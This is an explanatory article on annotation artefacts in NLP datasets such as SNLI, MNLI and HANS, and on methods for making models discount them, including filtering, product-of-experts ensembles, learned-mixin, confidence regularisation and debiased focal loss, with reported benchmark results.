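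The second example describes a limit that no real filter comes near. On the version of SNLI filtered with RoBERTa, people still agreed with the label 77.8% of the time, so much of the meaning had survived. The argument is stronger as a prediction that if researchers keep filtering with stronger models, a model that could do the whole task would eventually reject every answerable example. Filtering works only because the filtering model is limited, and it should be able to learn only the patterns that researchers want to remove.

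Schwartz and Stanovsky also ask whether balanced data is desirable. Fully balanced data would prevent a model from learning useful defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift or that elephants are usually taller than zebras. These defaults have exceptions, but a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should rely on them. The two researchers would rather give models more examples of negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change what a word implies, and let models decline to answer when the context is insufficient. They tested a sentiment classifier on a sentence expressing great surprise that a film was different from what the writer had thought. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence. They also suggest using far fewer task-specific training examples, so that a model has less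 opportunity to learn the annotators' habits.

The two papers disagree less about the use of defaults than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues grant that someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately should let the model use "amazing". They object when the aim is to test whether the model understands how a review expresses an opinion. A default can be harmless or even helpful in a working system and still spoil a test. The remaining disagreement is about training data, where balancing may remove knowledge the model needs and still leave artefacts in combinations of words.

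### Keeping the artefacts in

If artefacts will always remain, removing the obvious ones may only make the others harder to study. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) therefore do the reverse of filtering. They train a model only on examples that fit the dataset's patterns and test it on the exceptions. They want to find out whether a model can learn the task even when the training data favours a shortcut, and they don't recommend collecting data this way.

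They used three ways of finding exceptions, all with a small version of RoBERTa. The first chose the examples that were hardest for the model during training, and the second chose those that were hardest for a hypothesis-only model. The third grouped examples with similar representations inside a trained model and chose those whose label differed from the most common one in their group. The examples that fit the patterns made up 79% of MNLI's training data. The table gives the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model trained on all of MNLI, on a random 79%, and on only the examples that fit.

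| Test items from MNLI | Trained on everything | Trained on a random 79% | Trained without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 90.4% | 90.3% | 88.4% |
| Exceptions: hard to learn | 59.9% | 59.5% | 51.7% |
| Exceptions: hard from the hypothesis alone | 79.7% | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Exceptions: minority label in their group | 71.9% | 71.9% | 50.5% |

After the change, accuracy fell by two points on the ordinary test set and by 8 to 21 points on the exceptions. Some exceptions may have wrong labels, which would lower every score in their row. But wrong labels can't easily explain the drop from one column to the next, because the test items are the same.

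The effect on HANS was larger. On pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, RoBERTa scored 56.5% after training on all of MNLI, 55.7% after training on the random 79%, and 2.9% after training without the minority examples. It got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right in all three cases. Nobody had used HANS to choose what to remove, so a minority of MNLI's training examples must have provided nearly all of the model's resistance to the overlap shortcut. This may also explain why AFLite helped on HANS, since it makes these examples a larger share of the data.

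Datasets designed to contain fewer artefacts were just as vulnerable. Accuracy on ANLI's minority examples fell from 44.3% to 12.3% when Reif and Schwartz removed similar examples from the training data. After several rounds of adversarial writing, ANLI still contained patterns that led to the wrong answer for some kinds of example.

When Reif and Schwartz then put 20% of the exceptions back, the model recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that a few hundred swapped sentences can change a model's behaviour. Accuracy rose slowly after that, and even with 70% restored, the model did not match one trained on the full data.

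Reif and Schwartz also tried to repair the model without restoring any exceptions. Keeping only the most ambiguous third of the remaining examples raised accuracy on MNLI's minority items from 50.5% to 51.4%, and giving less weight to examples that a biased model finds easy raised it to 50.7%. Training on the full data gave 71.9%. On a dataset of duplicate questions, the same two repairs gained between one and two points, while the full data gained 42. This test is harsher than filtering would face on most datasets, because Reif and Schwartz had removed every exception they could identify. But it shows that filtering can make exceptions a larger share of the training data only if somebody has collected them.

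## How does ensemble training make a model discount a known bias?

Ensemble debiasing keeps the whole dataset and changes how the model learns from it, whereas filtering discards examples and any other useful information they contain. In the basic version, researchers must first identify the artefact, which papers on this method usually call a "bias". They then build a bias-only model, which can use only that artefact. For SNLI, this could be a hypothesis-only classifier. For the overlap shortcut, it could be a classifier given only measures of how many words the sentences share.

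Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use it as follows:

1. Train the bias-only model on the training data and then freeze it, so that it no longer changes. For each example, it gives every label a probability, *b*.
2. Train the main model, such as BERT, on the same data. It gives its own probabilities, *p*, but the training compares the correct label with a combination of the two:

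   combined prediction = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

3. At test time, drop the bias-only model and use *p* alone.

The softmax makes the combined probabilities add up to 1, so the formula amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and dividing by the total. This is why it is called a product of experts. The idea goes back to a 2002 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. Clark and colleagues proposed this use of it at about the same time as He, Zha and Wang.

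### An example with two labels

Suppose the labels are entailment and non-entailment, and the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The bias-only model gives *b* = (0.9, 0.1), and the main model, partway through its training, gives *p* = (0.6, 0.4). The products are 0.54 and 0.04, which normalise to a combined prediction of about (0.93, 0.07).

Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows how strongly an example pushes the main model to change. For the main model's score for the correct label (before the softmax turns scores into probabilities), the gradient's size is 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. This probability comes from *p* in ordinary training and from the combination in ensemble training.

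| Example | Correct label | Loss, ordinary | Loss, ensemble | Push, ordinary | Push, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the artefact | Entailment | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Breaks the artefact | Non-entailment | 0.92 | 2.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

In ordinary training, the example that breaks the artefact has 1.5 times as much influence on the model's update as the one that fits it. Ensemble training raises this ratio to more than 13.

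The push stops before the main model learns the opposite shortcut, provided the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. An accurate probability of 0.9 means that nine out of ten such pairs are entailments. In ordinary training, the nine push towards entailment with a total force of 9 × 0.40 = 3.6 and the tenth pushes back with 0.6, so the main model moves further towards entailment. In ensemble training, the nine push with a total of only 0.62 and the tenth with 0.93, so the main model moves back. The two sides balance when *p* = (0.5, 0.5), because the combined prediction is then (0.9, 0.1) and the forces are 9 × 0.1 and 1 × 0.9. At that point the main model no longer treats word overlap as evidence for either label. It can reduce the loss further only by finding something else that distinguishes the tenth pair from the other nine.

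Clark and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule. If the artefact and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known, then

p(label | example) ∝ p(label | rest) · p(label | artefact) / p(label)

The bias-only model supplies the second factor, so the main model is left to learn the first. p(label) is left out because MNLI's labels are about equally common.

A simpler method is to weight each example by 1 minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. In the example above, the weights would be 0.1 and 0.9. This works badly when an artefact only rules out wrong answers. To show this, Clark and colleagues added a token to each MNLI hypothesis. The token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about half in almost every example, so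 the weights were nearly all the same. On test items with random tokens, accuracy was 68.1% after ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with the product. A model trained on random tokens, which had no artefact to learn, scored 78.9%.

### Learning when to trust the bias-only model

The product can overcorrect if the independence assumption is false. Suppose the main model can recognise certain pairs, such as those with "unless", in which overlap correctly predicts entailment only half the time. The bias-only model can't distinguish these pairs from others, so it still gives (0.9, 0.1). The right combined prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which the main model can produce by giving *p* = (0.1, 0.9) to cancel out the bias-only model's prediction. When the main model is later used alone, it will be 90% confident in non-entailment for these pairs, although only half of them are non-entailments.

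Clark and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They put a token indicating a label at the start of each MNLI hypothesis, and a second token at the end that showed whether the first was informative or random. When the first token was random, an unbiased model would have given the label it indicated an average probability of 33%. The model trained with the product gave that label 22.5%, so it had learned to favour the other labels.

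Their solution is the learned-mixin, which adds an adjustable weight:

combined prediction = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) · log *b*)

The main model computes a non-negative value *g*(*x*) for each example *x*. A value of 1 gives the ordinary product, and a value of 0 leaves out the bias-only model. In the artificial dataset, *g* was 0.00 where the first token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere. The average probability for the indicated label rose to 34.5%, and accuracy on test items with random tokens rose from 71.9% to 75.8%.

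But the adjustable weight also offers a way around the repair. If *g* is 0 for every example, the combined prediction is just *p*, and training is back to normal. The main model can then learn the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add an entropy penalty to the loss:

penalty = *w* · H(softmax(*g*(*x*) · log *b*))

Entropy, H, is highest when the probabilities are equal, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. With *b* = (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.69 when *g* is 0, 0.33 when it is 1 and 0.07 when it is 2. The penalty is therefore largest when *g* is 0 and the bias-only model has no effect on the ensemble.

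The penalty was needed on Adversarial SQuAD, where a misleading sentence resembles the question. The bias-only model chose the sentence whose distinctive words best matched the question. Without the penalty, *g* averaged 0.13 and the main model's F1 score was 42.3, about the same as after ordinary training (42.5). With the penalty, *g* averaged 5.16 and F1 rose to 51.8, but F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

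Part of this gain came from knowing how the test was made. The misleading sentences never repeat a number or pronoun from the question, so Clark and colleagues had the bias-only model ignore numbers and pronouns. When it used all words, F1 rose only to 48.3. They also chose *w* using results on the test sets, because they had no separate data of the same kind, and they call this an important caveat.

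### Results on HANS and VQA-CP

For HANS, the bias-only model was a simple classifier that used five measures of overlap, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. The main model was BERT, trained on MNLI.

Clark and colleagues also tested the method on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. Many models guess the usual answer for a type of question and make little use of the picture. VQA-CP ("changing priors") is a 2018 rearrangement of an existing dataset that makes such guesses fail. For questions beginning "What sport", for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. The bias-only model's only input was which of 65 types the question belonged to.

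| Training method | HANS | MNLI | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% | 39.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% | 40.1% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% | 39.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% | 84.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 66.2% | 84.0% | 52.1% |

The product raised accuracy on HANS by 5.5 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. Reweighting raised HANS accuracy by more and lowered MNLI accuracy by less. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs and suspected that the ensembles made BERT's training less stable. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the comparison and reports that the product raised BERT's HANS score from 52.4% to 63.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points on the pairs that break the lexical overlap rule.

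The overall HANS score also hides a drop in accuracy on pairs whose hypothesis follows from the premise. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports that the product model of Clark and colleagues scored 71% on pairs whose hypothesis does not follow and 65% on pairs whose hypothesis does. In Sanh and colleagues' own experiments, ordinary BERT scored 27% and 98% on the same two groups. The product had made the main model much less likely to answer "entailment", and it now rejected about a third of the pairs for which that answer was correct.

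On VQA-CP, the product barely helped, while the learned-mixin gained over 9 points without the penalty and nearly 13 with it. The best earlier method had scored 42.3%. The learned-mixin probably did better than the product because a typical answer is much more reliable for some questions than for others of the same type. For example, the usual answer to "What color is" questions was "white". Without the penalty, *g* was 0.87 for a question about a door's colour and 0.11 for one about a tennis court. Across the test data, *g* was strongly correlated with how often the bias-only model was right.

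But the test doesn't show how much more the model used the photographs. Answers that are common in training are less common in the test, so a model could raise its score somewhat just by avoiding them.

Clark and colleagues did not report how much the repair reduced accuracy on ordinary questions, but the same three researchers measured this in a later study, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020). They used LXMERT, a stronger model pre-trained on images and captions. Training it in an ensemble with a bias-only model for question types raised its VQA-CP score from 57.7% to 70.3%. On questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers were the same as in training, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.8%.

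The loss of accuracy can be small if the bias-only model is weak. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the main model's agreement with the bias-only model, which saw only the hypothesis, fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. But the bias-only model scored 45.8%, far below the 67% that fastText reached in 2018, so it captured only some of the artefacts.

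### Confidence regularisation

Some loss of accuracy on ordinary items is expected, because the artefacts help there. But Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) argue in *Mind the Trade-off* that much of it is avoidable. When the bias-only model is confident and correct, the combined prediction is already good, so the main model learns almost nothing from the example, which effectively shrinks the training set. In a product model trained on MNLI, they found that the lost accuracy came mostly from these examples. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the MNLI accuracy but also returned the HANS score to its original low level.

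Their alternative, confidence regularisation, lets the main model learn the correct answer from every example but discourages high confidence in answers that the artefact already predicts. It has four steps:

1. Train a "teacher", a second copy of BERT, in the ordinary way and record its probabilities *t* for each training example.
2. Take the probability *β* that the bias-only model gives to the correct label.
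3. Soften the teacher's probabilities. The new probability for label *j* is

   *t*ⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ *t*ₖ^(1−β)

4. Train the main model to reproduce the softened probabilities instead of the correct label alone.

If *β* is 0, the teacher's probabilities stay the same, and as *β* approaches 1, they move towards being equal. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other label 0.1. For an example that breaks the artefact, with *β* = 0.1, the softened probabilities are about (0.88, 0.12). For an example that fits the artefact, with *β* = 0.9, they are about (0.55, 0.45). The correct label is still more probable, so the main model continues to learn from the example.

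Confidence regularisation raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, averaged over five runs, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MNLI's test set. Nearly all the HANS gain from confidence regularisation came from the subsequence pairs (53% to 67%) and the constituent pairs (58% to 67%). Accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs improved by less than a point.

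Some of the improvement was unrelated to the artefact. BERT still gained 3.3 points on HANS when Utama and colleagues trained it on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities. This technique, called distillation, makes a model less overconfident in general.

The advantage was also less clear against the hypothesis-only artefact. On the hard subset of MNLI, confidence regularisation raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.3%, half the gain of the product, which reached 79.8%. It avoided the product's loss of accuracy on ordinary MNLI items, scoring 84.6% compared with 83.5%.

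Ensemble training did worst on detecting duplicate questions. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and pairs that share many words usually do. PAWS is a stress test made of question pairs that use nearly the same words, but most of these pairs differ in meaning.

| BERT's training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
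|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Utama and colleagues traced this to the training data. The bias-only model could answer almost 80% of QQP's examples from word overlap. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP's examples, compared with 12% of MNLI's. Softening therefore left most of the targets close to even, so the main model had little to learn from them. The product made a larger difference, but it also made BERT reject many more real duplicates, as it had rejected entailments on HANS.

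The two kinds of repair can also work together. Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS examples to the QQP training data. These supplied pairs that QQP lacked, with high word overlap but different meanings. On other PAWS items, ordinary BERT trained with all 2,500 examples reached 71.6%, and BERT with confidence regularisation reached 77.1%.

### Finding the bias with a weaker model

All the methods so far require someone to describe the artefact well enough to build a model of it. Sanh and colleagues removed this requirement by replacing the bias-only model with TinyBERT, a version of BERT with 4 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) instead of 110 million. They trained TinyBERT on all of MNLI with access to both sentences, then froze it and trained ordinary BERT with the same product as before. They hoped that a model this small would learn mostly shortcuts.

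TinyBERT learned the known biases. It scored 67% on MNLI but predicted entailment for nearly every HANS example. Sanh and colleagues inspected 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation word in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment in another 51%, and in most of those the premise and hypothesis shared five or more words.

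| Model | MNLI | HANS, follows | HANS, does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, product with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

With the product, accuracy rose by nearly 30 points on the pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first. (This figure comes from the paper's table; its text gives 24.) Accuracy fell by 17 points on the pairs whose second sentence does follow, and by about 3 on MNLI. Adding the ordinary loss, as in the last row, halved the gain and reversed most of both drops. The average HANS score was nearly the same either way, at 68.8% or 67.9%. TinyBERT therefore did about as well as the hand-built overlap model had done for Clark and colleagues.

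The results were different on the hard subset of MNLI, which contains the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. BERT scored 77.0% there after ordinary training, 76.5% with the product and 77.6% with the mixed loss. TinyBERT had learned to associate negation with contradiction, but discounting its predictions barely changed BERT's accuracy on these items.

### Training the two models together

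In their 2020 study, Clark and colleagues tried the same approach with stronger small models, and it always failed. Some main models scored close to chance. The researchers concluded that the small models had learned much more than the artefact, so the main models were avoiding legitimate ways of doing the task.

They therefore trained the small and large models at the same time, which they call mixed-capacity ensembling. The loss has two parts:

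loss = loss of the combined prediction + *w* · loss of the small model's own prediction

Both models can represent simple patterns, but only the large model can represent complex ones. The second part makes training favour the small model for simple patterns. In principle, the simple patterns then collect in the small model, which Clark and colleagues drop after training.

A further step keeps both models from learning the same pattern. Suppose each model learns from word overlap that entailment has a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the two predictions and renormalising gives 0.99, but the correct figure is still 0.9. The models could correct this by lowering their confidence while both still representing the pattern. To prevent that, Clark and colleagues refit the last layer of each model on every batch of examples, so that each model's own predictions are as accurate as its features allow.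 The combined prediction can then improve only if one of the models stops representing the pattern.

| | Ordinary training | Mixed-capacity | Bias-only model for the known artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Held-out questions like the training data | 77.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| MNLI, hard subset | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| MNLI | 84.3% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

On VQA-CP, the method achieved most of the gain possible when the artefact is known, with about half the downside. Without the step that separates the two models, it scored only 59.1%. The results for mixed-capacity training also include an adjustment at test time. The small model may have learned something useful, such as that "How many" questions need a number, so Clark and colleagues used it to rule out answers to which it gives almost no probability. Without this adjustment, the VQA-CP score was 66.1%.

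On HANS, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4%, a smaller gain than with TinyBERT, and the separating step made almost no difference. The method also used some information about the tests, since Clark and colleagues chose *w* using data similar to the stress tests. However, they used one value, 0.2, for every dataset and did no tuning on HANS.

### A method from 2025

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, try to locate the shortcut in individual words. They first train BERT normally, then find the three words in each example that contribute most to its prediction. A small bias-only model, trained on 2,000 examples, predicts the label from BERT's representations of those three words. The more confident this model is, the more likely they are to mask the words in that example. Finally, they train a new BERT to answer correctly and to give similar predictions whether or not the words are masked.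 The requirement for similar predictions replaces the product, so the method is not strictly an ensemble.

It raised BERT's score from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS and from 77.0% to 78.8% on the hard subset of MNLI, with no change on MNLI itself (84.5%). The paper claims the best HANS result among the methods it compares, but its table lists 68.7% for an earlier method. On PAWS the score rose from 33.5% to 41.8%, while reweighting had reached 57.4% with a much larger drop on QQP.

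Influential words are not necessarily shortcuts. In Li and colleagues' example, masking "excellent" in a film review would remove the review's meaning. They therefore mask influential words only some of the time. Masking them every time reduced accuracy to 67.4% on HANS and 83.9% on MNLI. But their bias-only model may not reliably identify which examples rely on shortcuts. It scored 97% on MNLI from three words, while BERT scores 84.5% from both sentences. BERT's representation of a word also reflects the words around it, and the test examples came from MNLI's training set, so the bias-only model probably had access to much more information than three suspicious words.

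### Does a weak model learn the artefact first?

The methods that don't need a description of the artefact assume that what a limited model learns, or what a model learns most easily, is the artefact and not the task. Clark and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that this isn't guaranteed but holds for most of the artefacts researchers have found. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds some theoretical support with a proof for one very simple learning problem.

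The assumption can fail because the weak model is too capable. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with versions of up to 41 million parameters. With the largest, the main model correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, but only 3% of those in which it does. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, worse than random guessing. The weak model was confidently correct on so many examples that the main model learned mainly from the ones the weak model got wrong.

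Even a small model learns some of the task. In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) attribute this partly to training the model to choose among all the labels at once. Because the probabilities add up to 1, lowering one label's probability raises the others, even if the example contains no artefact that points to them. In their experiments, a model trained this way learned artefacts more slowly, and features of the real task sooner, than one that answered a yes-or-no question. They therefore trained a separate small classifier for each label ("contradiction or not") and gave more weight to examples that fit that label's artefacts. With these classifiers in the product, BERT reached 72.6% on HANS, up from 67.9% without them. It scored 94% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and 52% on pairs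 where it does not. Its MNLI accuracy was 82.7%, nearly two points below ordinary BERT.

Some simple patterns are also worth keeping. When Sanh and colleagues applied the product to SQuAD, BERT's F1 score fell from 88.7 to 83.1 on ordinary questions and hardly changed on adversarial ones. Adding the ordinary loss improved both scores. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the weak model had learned useful information that the main model should not have discarded entirely.

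The main model can also still use an artefact that is too complex for the weak model to learn. But a weak model can find artefacts that a test with part of the input hidden would miss. Clark and colleagues coloured stripes on images of handwritten digits so that a pair of colours revealed the label but a single colour did not, modelled on the code words that Feng and colleagues had hidden in SNLI. When the colours became random at test time, accuracy was 88.8% with ordinary training and 92.4% with mixed-capacity training. Clark and colleagues expect artefacts too complex for the weak model to do less harm, because the main model is also less likely to learn them, but they don't test this.

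A weak model can identify an artefact perfectly and still be of no use if the training data contains no exceptions to it. Sanh and colleagues added a prefix to 20,000 MNLI hypotheses and varied how often it indicated the correct label. Once at least 60% of the prefixes did so, training BERT in a product of experts with the weak model made it more accurate than ordinary training did on test items with random prefixes. As the proportion approached 100%, the accuracy of BERT trained this way also fell, because very few training examples remained in which the prefix indicated the wrong label.

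## Do the gains from discounting biases carry over to other tests?

Researchers usually design a bias-only model with a particular stress test in mind. If they discount word overlap and BERT's score on HANS rises, the repair has worked on its intended test, but they don't yet know whether BERT does the task better or has only stopped following one rule. To find out, they need to use tests that played no part in the design and measure how much the model relies on other shortcuts before and after the repair.

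### From SNLI to twelve other datasets

The most favourable evidence comes from Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. They trained the main model and the bias-only model at the same time, and compared product of experts with a method of their own, debiased focal loss. This multiplies the ordinary loss for each example by a weight:

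loss = −(1 − *b*)^γ · log *p*

Here *b* is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label, and *p* is the main model's probability for it. The setting γ controls how steeply the weight falls as *b* rises. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives the simple reweighting that Clark and colleagues tried. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2. At that setting, an example that fits the artefact (*b* = 0.9) has a weight of 0.01 and an exception (*b* = 0.1) has a weight of 0.81. The exception therefore counts 81 times as much, compared with 9 times under simple reweighting.

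A weight this steep can overshoot. Take ten pairs with complete word overlap, nine of them entailments, and a main model that has noticed nothing about them except the overlap. Let *q* be the probability that it gives to entailment. The nine entailments push *q* up and the exception pushes it down, and the two forces balance when

9 × 0.01 × (1 − *q*) = 0.81 × *q*

This gives *q* = 0.1. The main model would treat overlap as evidence against entailment, which reverses the old shortcut. With γ = 1, the balance is at 0.5, as it is with product of experts. BERT can use much more information than overlap, so the calculation gives only the direction of the effect. But a reversed shortcut would help on any test where the original one usually fails.

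Both methods worked on the tests that matched the bias-only models. One dataset was FEVER, where a model decides whether some evidence supports a claim. In FEVER's symmetric test, each claim appears with each label, so the claim alone doesn't reveal the answer.

| Bias-only model uses | Test | Ordinary BERT | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | SNLI | 90.5% | 89.6% | 90.1% |
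| Hypothesis | SNLI, hard subset | 80.5% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| Claim | FEVER | 86.0% | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| Claim | FEVER, symmetric test | 56.5% | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| Word overlap and similarity | MNLI | 84.5% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Word overlap and similarity | HANS | 61.9% | 69.3% | 66.3% |

InferSent, an older and weaker model, lost much more on the whole SNLI test set. Debiased focal loss lowered its score there from 84.2% to 73.5%, while raising its score on the hard subset from 68.9% to 73.1%. The two scores ended up almost equal, so InferSent no longer did better on items where the artefacts pointed to the right answer.

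Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues then took BERT models trained on SNLI, with the hypothesis-only bias discounted, and tested them on twelve other datasets.

| Dataset | What it tests | Ordinary | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | How word meanings combine | 57.1% | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| ADD1 | Adding one adjective | 87.3% | 88.9% | 87.9% |
| DPR | What a pronoun refers to | 49.5% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
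| SPR | Roles of people and things in an event | 59.9% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| FN+ | Paraphrases | 53.2% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| JOCI | Common sense | 50.1% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| MPE | Several premises at once | 69.5% | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| SciTail | Science questions | 67.6% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| GLUE diagnostics | Many linguistic phenomena | 54.1% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| QQP | Duplicate questions | 67.8% | 69.3% | 68.6% |
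| MNLI, two test sets | General NLI | 74.4%, 74.0% | 73.6%, 74.0% | 73.6%, 73.5% |

Both methods scored higher than ordinary BERT on all ten datasets other than MNLI, by an average of about 1.2 points for debiased focal loss and 1.1 for the product. On MNLI, the change was between zero and −0.8 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected no gain there, because MNLI's artefacts closely resemble SNLI's, so using them does not lower a model's score.

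The gains are impressively consistent, but they are small, and the comparison favours the repaired models. For each dataset, the researchers tried seven debiasing strengths and chose the one that did best on that dataset's development examples. Ordinary BERT had no such setting to adjust. They tuned the strength separately because datasets share SNLI's artefacts to different degrees and so need different amounts of correction, but this means that anyone applying the method to a new dataset would first need labelled examples from it. The researchers also don't report how much the results vary between training runs, which matters when most of the gains are under two points.

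Filtering SNLI with AFLite produced a similar pattern. Compared with training on the full dataset, it led to large gains on HANS but changed scores on most other tests by only a few points.

### Several biases in one dataset

A repair for one bias might also weaken other biases, strengthen them or leave them unchanged. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues checked this for two biases in MNLI by scoring each repaired model on the test for the other bias. They also combined the repairs, multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of both bias-only models for product of experts and averaging the two bias-only predictions for debiased focal loss.

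| BERT's training | MNLI | MNLI, hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Product, discounting the hypothesis alone | 84.9% | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Product, discounting overlap | 84.6% | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Product, discounting both | 84.4% | 78.6% | 68.0% |
| Debiased focal loss, discounting both | 84.5% | 78.4% | 69.1% |

Discounting the hypothesis-only bias didn't help on HANS. The score fell by 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary BERT (1.9 points), so it isn't evidence that BERT relied more on overlap than before. Discounting overlap hardly helped on the hard subset. Discounting both biases together gave most of the hard-subset gain from discounting the hypothesis-only bias alone, and all of the HANS gain from discounting overlap alone. One training run can apparently deal with two biases if both have already been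 described.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, got worse results with three bias-only models. They reused Clark and colleagues' word-overlap model and trained two more, one on the hypothesis alone and one on sentence length. They then used each of the three to repair BERT with Clark and colleagues' methods, and ran each repaired model on a wide range of tests. The table shows the results of simple reweighting for each bias, followed by two ways of combining the repairs. In the column "weights multiplied", one model is trained with the product of the three weights. In the last column, three separately repaired models make a joint prediction.

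| Test | Ordinary | Overlap | Hypothesis | Length | Weights multiplied | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 54.6 | 72.5 |
| SNLI, hard subset | 72.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Misleading patterns in the hypothesis | 73.9 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Misleading words across both sentences | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
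| Antonyms and related words | 85.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| Premise and hypothesis swapped | 82.6 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Average of four general NLI tests | 58.0 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

Discounting overlap raised the HANS score by over 5 points and lowered the score for misleading hypothesis patterns by over 3. Most of the other changes were small and went in both directions. BERT did slightly worse after each single repair on the general tests, which weren't designed to expose shortcuts, whether Liu and colleagues used reweighting or product of experts.

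The length repair had the most puzzling result. It raised the score on the length test by only 0.4 points, but lowered HANS by 7 points and MNLI by 3. The length-only model scored 41.3%, about 6 points better than always guessing the most common label. A model that weak should give similar probabilities to most examples, so the weights should be nearly equal and the training close to normal. HANS scores vary enough between runs that the 7-point drop could partly be chance, but MNLI scores are much more stable, so the losses probably have some cause other than the removal of a length shortcut.

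This may also explain why the combined model did so badly on HANS. Multiplying the weights has a more general problem. Suppose a pair breaks the overlap pattern, which gives it a weight of 0.9, but its hypothesis contains a typical clue to the label, which gives it a weight of 0.2. Its combined weight is 0.18, so the main model learns little from it, although such exceptions would teach the model not to rely on overlap. Each added bias leaves fewer examples with enough weight to affect training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected some loss in performance because the model has to learn from examples that suit both repairs, but with two biases the loss was small.

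Combining three separate models avoids the problem and gave the best overall results, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence for keeping the repairs apart. The combination scored 72.5% on HANS and its best member scored 69.2%, but pooling the predictions of several models often improves accuracy even when none of them has been repaired. A fair comparison would be with three ordinary BERTs combined, and the table includes only a single ordinary BERT.

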